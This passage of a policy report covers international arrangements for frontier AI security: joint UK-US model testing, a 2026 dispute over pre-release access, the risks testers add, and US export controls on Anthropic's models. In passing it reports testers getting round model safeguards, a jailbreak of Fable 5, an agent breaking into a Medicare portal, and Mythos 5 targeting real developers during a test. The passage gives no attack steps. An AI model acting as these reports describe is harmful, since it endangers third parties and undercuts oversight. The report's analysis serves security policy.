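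*Qualified auditors* are scarcer. Firms that test banks and cloud providers could probably learn to assess SL3, since most of its controls come from a catalogue they know. In Britain, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats the supply of trustworthy AI assessors as a problem to solve, and discusses the market's difficulties and possible government interventions. The shortage is international. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries it covered were weaker in verification and compliance than in setting up institutions. Frontier AI security also has no peer-review body, although the accreditation bodies that review each other in other fields could host one.

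*Access to classified threat information* is the hardest to arrange. An auditor can check a developer against a list of controls without knowing any secrets, but judging whether those controls would stop a particular intelligence service requires knowing how that service works. The UK-Canada text provides Five Eyes channels for threat reports, but those connect governments, not private auditors. Allies recognise each other's security clearances for defence contractors under bilateral agreements, so they have a model for clearing an auditor from a partner country, though the government holding the secrets would still decide what that auditor could see.

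Mutual recognition also requires each partner to have its own requirements and assessors, a condition taken for granted in every precedent. The United States has no federal authority that certifies weight security, so for now an ally would have no American certificate to recognise. Illinois's audits from 2028 or the assessors proposed in the FRONTIER Act could begin to fill that gap.

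## Shared model testing and exchange of security information

Governments that cannot yet rely on each other's certificates can still test models together and warn each other about threats. Britain's AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. AISI needs the developer's consent for each test, and in September 2026 it became clear that it also needs the US government's consent.

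These tests rarely examine a developer's defences, but they matter for security requirements because the damage a thief could do with a stolen model depends on its capabilities. If a government knows that a model can carry out cyberattacks without human help, it has a reason to ask for stronger protection of the model's weights.

### How a government gets to test a foreign model

An institute needs the developer's agreement before it can test a model. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. A company that works with AISI can decide which version of a model to hand over and how long before launch to do so.

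The institutes then need an agreement with each other. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists their plans: a common approach to testing, staff exchanges, shared information about the capabilities and risks of models, and at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which avoids the problem of secrecy. The British AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that the two institutes would "share model access". They would need the developer's permission, since neither institute owns the models it tests.

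British and Australian ministers signed a similar memorandum on 25 May 2026, 24 days before OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. The institutes will share research findings and information on frontier capabilities, and will develop good practice for evaluations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The announcement also mentions staff exchanges, but it does not promise Australia access to unreleased models or mention incident reports.

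### What testers see and what happens to the results

A test can be shallow or deep depending on the access. Hurel and colleagues use three levels, which other researchers had developed.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to questions, and basic documentation | Basic checks and a search for vulnerabilities |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each word; the ability to retrain the model on chosen examples; more detail on training and safeguards | A better search for capabilities the model does not readily show |
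| White-box | The weights, architecture, training data and the developer's internal findings | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

Government institutes have received more than black-box access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had worked with models at several stages of development, non-public configurations, early safeguards and internal security information (summarised in eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). They also saw data from the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests.

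The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its results to the developer but is more cautious about sharing them with others, because a full description of how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers do the same. AISI does publish general findings. In April 2026, for example, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

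No memorandum obliges a developer to fix the flaws a tester finds, but developers often do because they would rather not release a model with them. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its specialists working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US institute had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Together, they let an attacker take control of the agent's computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. If it had refused, the institute could have complained but not delayed the launch.

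### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In November 2024, the British and American institutes published their first joint pre-release test of a model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. They compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, and gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

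In the cyber tests, the model had to break into insecure computer systems. It succeeded in 32.5% of the American institute's tasks, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. On the British institute's "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, it succeeded in 36%, compared with 29% for the best comparison model. Working alone, the American institute would have concluded that the model was slightly behind, and the British institute that it was clearly ahead. The difference probably came from the choice of tasks, since the British set included the institute's own unpublished challenges.

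Both institutes found that they could usually get around the safeguards in the version they tested, and the US institute did so with publicly available methods. Anthropic released the model anyway. The institutes had limited time and staff, and warned against treating the results as a complete assessment.

Although the test was joint, each institute used its own tasks and tools, so the exercise did not show whether one could reproduce the other's results. A government would need to know that before relying on a partner's test in place of its own.

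### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has worked on shared model testing and the exchange of security information. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. It started with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology says the country's AI Security Institute uses the network to share good practice with research bodies in the world's major economies.

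In their first exercise, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. They examined its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to add made-up facts when working from a given text. They found that small differences in method, including how a tester hosts the model, could change the scores. A later exercise, in July 2025, applied the same approach to AI agents, and one part of it covered cybersecurity.

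An openly available model suits joint testing because ten institutes can use it without asking permission. But relying on such models excludes the hardest cases, which are the unreleased models that most worry governments. The network has no access of its own to offer a member if a developer or ally refuses to share those models.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the model to AISI for testing before release. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which relayed the FT's report without verifying it. Comparable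 American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the older Mythos 5.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A senior administration official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies", and added that this was the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

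The report came at an awkward time for Britain, two days after Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump at the UN and proposed a leading role for AISI in AI safety. The two governments were also starting a partnership on military AI, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. The British government played the matter down, saying only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies, in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

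On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped it after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan said in a speech the next day that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, NDTV Profit reported.

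Some of this is on the record and some is not.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| The White House asked both companies to withhold new models | An unnamed US official and an unnamed British official |
| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Politico, without a named source |
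| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of the request | No named source; Anthropic has given no reason |
| AISI can again test the latest models before release | Narayan, publicly |
| Narayan's lobbying changed the White House's mind | The Telegraph |

The request is fairly well established, since officials of both governments described it to different outlets. Anthropic's motive is less certain. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that a White House order prompted the company to restrict Mythos 5.1. But the model came out on 1 September, and nobody has published the date of the request. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners, which is consistent with Butcher's account but doesn't prove it. Sources also differ on whether the White House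 "ordered" or "asked", and "asked" is safer because no report mentions a legal basis.

The policy may not have excluded AISI entirely. According to De Zoete's letter, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. That is consistent with the official's account if US agencies had already finished with Astra.

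The US government has not published the terms of the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether US agencies still expect to test models first, or whether the change covers any institute besides Britain's.

### What access by consent is worth

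Britain had a memorandum with the US, years of cooperation with both companies, and an institute better funded than its American counterpart. It still lost access to at least one model because of a decision it had no say in, as far as anyone has reported. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that countries reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

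The American position has some logic. A model that can find serious software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed theirs, so a government would naturally want to patch its own systems first. Britain might well do the same with a British model. But the second country to test a model has less time to influence its safeguards. If a company gave US agencies the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and launched shortly afterwards, AISI would have few days to test the model while the developer could still change them.

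Allies might accept this if they could read the American results instead, but at present they would have trouble doing so. The US institute, until recently called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could soften unwelcome findings, while others think it could bring the institute more influence and money.

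AISI's expertise is probably Britain's best source of leverage. Its larger staff finds things that developers and CAISI might miss, and a company that leaves it out loses a free expert evaluation. But developers are easier to persuade on these grounds than a government that has decided to control who sees American models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how the US had already gone further in June by ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

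MPs and Lord Tarassenko have called for a British law giving AISI a right of access to models. Such a law would bind developers but not the American government, so an American company could face a British demand for its model and an American request to withhold it. The company might then delay its British launch, leaving both British users and AISI without access to the model.

### Threat warnings and incident reports

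To protect a model, a developer needs to know who is trying to steal it and how, and the best information often comes from intelligence agencies. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, points out that these agencies have threat intelligence and offensive skills that private security teams lack. It calls for continuous sharing and joint analysis between the agencies and AI developers.

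Suppose Britain's signals intelligence agency learns that a foreign service plans to bribe engineers at an American developer. Under the usual practice among the Five Eyes, the agency marks the report with the countries that may read it and sends it through a secure channel. Its American counterpart cannot pass the report to anyone else without British permission. If nobody at the company has a security clearance, the agencies have to write a version that leaves out how Britain found out. They might tell the company to check the staff who manage its storage servers without explaining why, and a busy company may not take the warning seriously enough.

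Developers also have to share information with governments. A developer that has had an intrusion may hesitate to describe its network to a government, because the description would help the next attacker, and perhaps a competitor, if it leaked. *AI Security Priorities* therefore says partnerships should protect both the agencies' tools and the companies' infrastructure while giving developers advice they can act on.

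Countries outside the Five Eyes get less information. Britain and Canada have agreed to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports on AI, but Japan, South Korea and the EU's AI Office cannot read those reports without special permission. The classified benchmarks in the US review of models are another barrier. One project in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes publishing the criteria for becoming one of the review's "trusted partners", so that allies would at least know how to qualify.

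British law may similarly limit which countries can receive ordinary incident reports. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would allow sharing abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. That excludes Japan, South Korea and Singapore, although all three have AI institutes in the International Network. If an escaped agent attacked a British hospital and then a Japanese one, British officials would need another legal route to share information gathered under the Bill to warn Japan.

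Companies also share security information with each other. Meserole told Congress that the Frontier Model Forum had set up the first mechanism for sharing information about threats to frontier AI. The Forum can move faster than governments because its members don't need security clearances to discuss an attack. But Mistral, Cohere and xAI are not members.

The US government has planned an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Such centres collect warnings from individual companies and share them with the rest of the industry. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors in AI models, objects that the plan covers critical infrastructure companies that use AI but not AI developers. It proposes a centre that would connect developers, data-centre operators and national security agencies. An attack on one developer could then serve as a warning to the others. Allies would also benefit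 if American agencies were willing to share the warnings with them.

### Every tester is another place to attack

Meta gave approved outside researchers files of its first LLaMA model that they could copy. In early 2023, someone posted the complete model, including its weights, on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues blame the leak on a combination of human and technical errors and weak protection.

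The risk of losing a model grows with the number of testers that hold a copy. If ten institutes each held one, and each had an independent 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would lose it is almost 10%. These figures are only illustrative, but the added risk is a reason a developer might accept testing by one foreign institute and refuse the other nine.

The risk a tester adds depends on its access. With black-box access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so an attacker who breaches the testing institute cannot steal them there. The attacker could still steal a password and query an unreleased model that has few safeguards, or collect enough answers to train an imitation. White-box access gives the most reliable results but is also the most dangerous to grant, because it exposes the weights unless the tester works inside the developer's systems.

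Hurel and colleagues tried to make the trade-off manageable. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers. They sorted the risks into seven categories:

- theft of the model;
- theft of enough know-how to rebuild it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen login credentials;
- access that stays open after the test has ended.

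The matrix then rates how serious each risk is for each kind of access. One conclusion is that seemingly harmless access can lead to something worse. In August 2025, for instance, attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases. They used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from companies they had not broken into directly.

The recommended protections are familiar from other fields of security. A tester should receive only the access needed for a test, for a limited time. The developer and the tester should agree beforehand who is responsible for each protection. The report also recommends that the field agree on common names for levels of access and report incidents so that everyone can revise the rules. Common names would help two governments that want to share a test, because both would understand "grey-box access for four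 weeks" to mean the same thing.

The framework has two limitations here. Google paid for the project, though the report says its views are not necessarily the company's. The framework also leaves out government regulators as testers. A developer may worry that a government testing an unreleased model will use it for espionage, and a foreign intelligence service has more reason to attack a government institute that holds several companies' models than a small research group that holds one.

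A model can also cause harm from the tester's site without being stolen. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real software developers during an AISI cyber test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI said the test conditions did not reflect how customers use the model, and compared the case with the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer. Institutes that test dangerous agents therefore need the same kind of containment that governments want from developers.

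A ban on outside testers would still not be safe. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the companies' own security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping AISI out would remove one target but leave the main one, the companies themselves, exposed, and the public would lose an independent check.

Partners can reduce the risk by sharing people and results more than copies of models. Under the memoranda with the United States and Australia, a specialist from either country could join a test in London, see how AISI reached its findings and take that knowledge home. The developer would need to vet one more person but would not need to secure another computer system.

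## Export controls and limits on allies' access to models

In June 2026 the White House used an export control, a ban on sending something abroad without a government licence, and Anthropic responded by taking two models offline worldwide for more than two weeks. In September the White House took the milder step of asking American developers to delay British testers' access to new models. Export controls can cut off partners, but they can also raise security abroad, because the US government can make better protection a condition of the licence.

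### How a licence carries a security requirement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. When a company applies for an export licence, BIS can grant it, grant it with conditions, or refuse it.

Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia wants to buy advanced American chips. BIS could license the sale on condition that the buyer vets its staff and records who enters the building. Even if Malaysian law requires neither, the buyer will probably agree, because it cannot get the chips otherwise. American rules still apply to the chips after delivery, so the buyer may need a second American licence to resell them to a company in a third country.

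A licence exception lets an exporter skip applying for a licence if the sale meets published conditions. The US government can use exceptions to favour allies, and it can attach security conditions to both exceptions and licences.

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. If BIS controlled a model's weights, a developer in California might need a licence before a British engineer on a work visa could handle them. This would limit insider access, but on the basis of nationality, which is a poor guide to who might steal a model.

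### The AI Diffusion rule

The fullest attempt to use export controls this way was the AI Diffusion rule, which BIS issued on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. One of its stated aims was to raise security abroad. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described a need to work with companies and foreign governments on "critical security and trust standards" as they built up their AI industries.

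The AI diffusion rule put model weights on the US export control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California later adopted. BIS would normally refuse a licence to export such weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The rule exempted openly released weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. The EU's Code of Practice included a similar exemption six months later.

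The control also applied to models trained outside the United States if the developer used controlled American chips. A French company that trained a large closed model in Paris on such chips could have needed American permission to send the model's weights to a customer in Brazil.

How strictly the rule applied depended on the country.

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Controlled model weights |
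|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 18 partners, including the other Five Eyes members, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU countries | Almost no limits | Licence exception, with security conditions |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Singapore and Poland | Limits for each country and company, with an exception for small orders | Licence normally refused |
| Restricted | China and other countries under a US arms embargo | Existing tight controls continued | Licence normally refused |

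The first two groups both included countries in the EU's single market. Germany was in the trusted group and Poland was not, although the AI Act applies in both.

### Security conditions for foreign data centres

The exception for model weights covered companies headquartered in a trusted country. They could keep the weights almost anywhere outside the restricted countries, but only in a facility that met three paragraphs of the Bureau of Industry and Security's security guidelines. The text of the exception in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) seems to apply this condition even inside a trusted country. If so, a British company that received an American developer's weights would have had to meet an American standard for storing them in Britain, even though no law there set a standard.

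Data-centre owners could also apply for a general authorisation, so that they would not need a licence for each shipment of chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), applicants would have to show secure ownership, staff and supply chains, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security scheme for the cloud services it buys.

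A company from a trusted country could use this authorisation to build in most of the world if it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in trusted countries and put less than 7% in any single country outside the group. A company from the middle group could apply for one country at a time and buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027. Without an authorisation or a licence, a buyer in a middle-group country could get only about 1,700 chips a year. A data-centre owner in Poland or the United Arab Emirates therefore had a strong commercial reason to meet the American standard.

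Buyers in trusted countries could get chips more easily, but they still had to sign a certificate promising that, without BIS's permission, they would not pass the chips to companies from outside the trusted group or rent them to such companies to train controlled models. A British cloud provider, for example, would have had to apply American policy to its own customers.

One weakness of the rule as a way to raise security was that BIS did not consider whether the trusted countries' laws required developers to protect model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS chose these countries because their governments had measures against diversion, the illicit resale of controlled goods, and because their economies encouraged companies to make good use of AI. A country in the middle group would therefore not have moved up by passing an excellent law on model security.

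### Why the rule was withdrawn

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) quotes the Trump administration as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies. BIS also objected that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Chip and AI executives had opposed the rule from the start, and EU officials had feared losing access to chips.

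The security conditions for model weights in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), never took effect. Companies had until January 2026 to meet them, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. Nobody therefore knows how many foreign data centres would have improved their defences or whether BIS could have checked them.

BIS promised to replace the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes three guidance documents that BIS issued on the day of the announcement, which covered chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips, and dealings in Chinese chips. Earlier controls on chip sales to China remained, but the US had no general system for licensing exports of models. In June 2026, when the administration decided that a particular model was dangerous, it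 wrote a letter to the company.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, and the order followed within about 24 hours, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

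Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

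As written, the order made no exception for allied governments. It barred staff at Britain's AISI from using Fable 5, though AISI had helped test the model's safeguards before launch. Anthropic had agreed with the EU earlier that month to give ENISA access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. But the official who spoke to Axios said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened the defences of its own national security agencies, which might take a few weeks.

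### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS has often used such letters to stop chip sales to China. The control can start at once because it requires no public consultation. Just Security described the tool as ordinary but the breadth of this order as unprecedented, because these letters usually concern specific buyers.

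The letter rested on two legal provisions. One allows controls on items that might serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review found this an odd basis for an order that applied equally to Canadians. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

A harder problem is whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might control:

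- **The weights.** These are the technology itself and fit export law best. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect a developer's foreign staff.
- **Dangerous answers.** An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could count as controlled technical information. That would justify blocking such answers, and it would justify blocking the whole model only if the developer's filters did not work.
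- **Any use of the model.** This is the least certain. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software online, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

The government might argue that using a model amounts to export because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from one to something like its source code. On that reasoning, the risk of imitation should not turn every conversation with a model into an export.

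Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Whether export law covers only a model's weights or also its use matters a great deal to allies. If it covers only weights, the US government can stop a developer from placing a copy of its model in a German data centre. If it also covers use, the government can cut off every German subscriber by letter as well.

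### How users regained access

The controls lasted 18 days, and most users waited until the day after they ended.

| Date | What changed | Who was still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US institutions could use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees. So could Anthropic's foreign staff. | All other users of Mythos 5 and all users of Fable 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls on both models. | The public, until Anthropic restored the service |
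| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services. | Customers who used it through other companies' clouds, and Glasswing partners not yet approved |

Allied organisations that wanted Mythos 5 for cyber defence were last in line for access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that after the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with the US government about access for the remaining partners, in the US and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give these partners access, but it evidently still wanted the government's agreement.

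Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the US was cautious partly because officials worried that some partners with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China. They reportedly had a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. South Korea is a US treaty ally and was in the trusted group under the Diffusion rule.

The conditions for restoring access concerned misuse. Anthropic trained a new classifier to screen requests and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

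Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Nothing published about the settlement requires the company to protect its model weights better. The closest commitment is to work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

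In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to impose new licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved institutions "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

### The case for the order

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defended the order as a last resort. He said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets out the more general argument that if officials think foreigners may be gaining a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

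This approach is reasonable when delay could allow irreversible damage, such as from a wave of cyberattacks. The strength of the case for it here depends on what Amazon found. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's findings also included code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which every model Anthropic tested could produce. If these results are right, foreign attackers could already get elsewhere anything the order kept from them.

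Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. Officials could not have known on 12 June how far the technique would go. But that uncertainty would have justified a pause of a few days more easily than an 18-day pause, since Anthropic needed only to run the same requests through other models to make the comparison.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on how its models could be used, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 that month, the White House asked it to limit access but sent no such letter. OpenAI agreed to the request, however, while the government says Anthropic had refused one. Rasser argues that the process was flawed whatever the motive,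 because the government had no trusted way to check one company's claim about another's product.

### How allies and security experts responded

Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Leading critics called the decision self-defeating, saying it had pushed allies away and weakened their common defence. They argued that defenders were using these models to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that more than 80 signatories, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, backed Anthropic's view of the threat. That figure is probably an earlier count for the same letter.

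Governments were more restrained. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", HEAL Security reported. Semafor described European and other allied officials as frustrated at depending on decisions made in Washington.

It is harder to show that any ally changed its policy because of the order. The German Marshall Fund connects the order with a wider European effort to rely less on American technology, including a package of technological sovereignty measures and decisions by French and German intelligence agencies to replace the American software company Palantir. But it cites no official who gives the suspension as the reason, and the Palantir decisions concern a different company and product. The closest match to a policy response is the Commission's July action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which is meant to create structured ways for Europeans to get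 secure access to advanced models. Its timing and subject fit, but the Commission already had enough reasons for such a plan before June.

### Export licences and agreed standards compared

A licence requirement is much faster than a technical standard. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours, whereas a standard can take years to become law, so no standards body could respond to a jailbreak discovered that week.

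A standard agreed in advance could still speed up the decision. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a standard for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point. Governments could agree on the score at which they would restrict a model, so that partners knew what would trigger a shutdown, but they would need someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

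A licence that one official can change by letter gives partners little certainty. The Diffusion rule was more predictable in principle, because it published a list of countries and set chip limits several years ahead, but it lasted four months. Standards bodies change their standards more slowly, usually by a vote of their members. However, a standard only specifies how a company in Japan should protect a model and does not oblige anyone to supply one. The company could meet every requirement and still lose access the next day unless the United States also agreed to limit its use of export controls against partners who complied, and the San Francisco Declaration contains no such limit.

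A restriction's effect on a partner's own security depends on what the partner can gain by improving it. The Diffusion rule let data-centre owners buy more chips if they met the American standard. The order of June 2026 offered allies nothing similar. A flaw in an American company's product triggered the order, so Britain and Germany could not have regained access sooner by improving their own defences.

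Uncertainty about access also weakens an existing bargain. Suppose a data-centre owner would have to spend $50 million on security to gain access worth $80 million. If the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the US government will withdraw access, the expected value of that access falls to $40 million, less than the security would cost. The owner might do better to buy a less capable model that nobody can switch off. The German Marshall Fund notes that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 can.

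Allies have some power to bargain for better terms. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea make equipment and components that the AI industry needs, so the German Marshall Fund argues that no control on frontier AI will work without them. It considers existing international export-control groups too slow, because they have many members and decide by consensus. It proposes a smaller coalition with common rules on access and a transatlantic working group to settle disputes, building on a US-EU commitment to pursue mutual recognition in cybersecurity. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a RAND study, gives some support to starting with standards. It examined four ways the AI industry might develop and found that making American and European tests and standards compatible was likely to benefit the United States in all of them.

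Rasser would keep an emergency power but put it under a new US agency with a legal duty to review the security risks of frontier models. Congress would have to create the agency, which would check claims like Amazon's and choose a remedy in proportion to the danger. The US could eventually recognise allies' own reviews.

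## When to match a partner's rules and when to differ

A country can usually match some of a partner's rules and differ on others. For example, it can adopt a partner's list of protections for model weights and still write its own rule on incident reports. Whether to match depends on the requirement, because matching closes some gaps but can also spread a partner's mistakes.

### The case for matching

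A developer that faces the same requirement in several countries can comply once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as both the safety framework required by California's SB 53 and the public summary called for in the EU's Code of Practice. If Britain demanded another document with different definitions, the engineers who secure OpenAI's model weights would have to help write it. For companies this rich, the loss of those engineers' time may matter more than the expense.

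Matching also gives companies less reason to move work to the country with the weakest rules. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, warns of a "race to the bottom" in which governments avoid strict rules for fear of falling behind. Regulation influences where developers build. *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (Shehadi, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved a planned British data centre in April 2026 because of uncertainty over copyright law and high energy costs. But there seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving to escape a security requirement, perhaps because few of these requirements are demanding enough yet to make moving worthwhile.

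Countries with the same rule can also bargain together. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Britain asked on its own for an exemption from the American export order on Anthropic's models, and that Washington's answer was "zero chance". A joint request from Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU would have come from a much larger group of customers, though Washington might still have refused.

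### The weakest site

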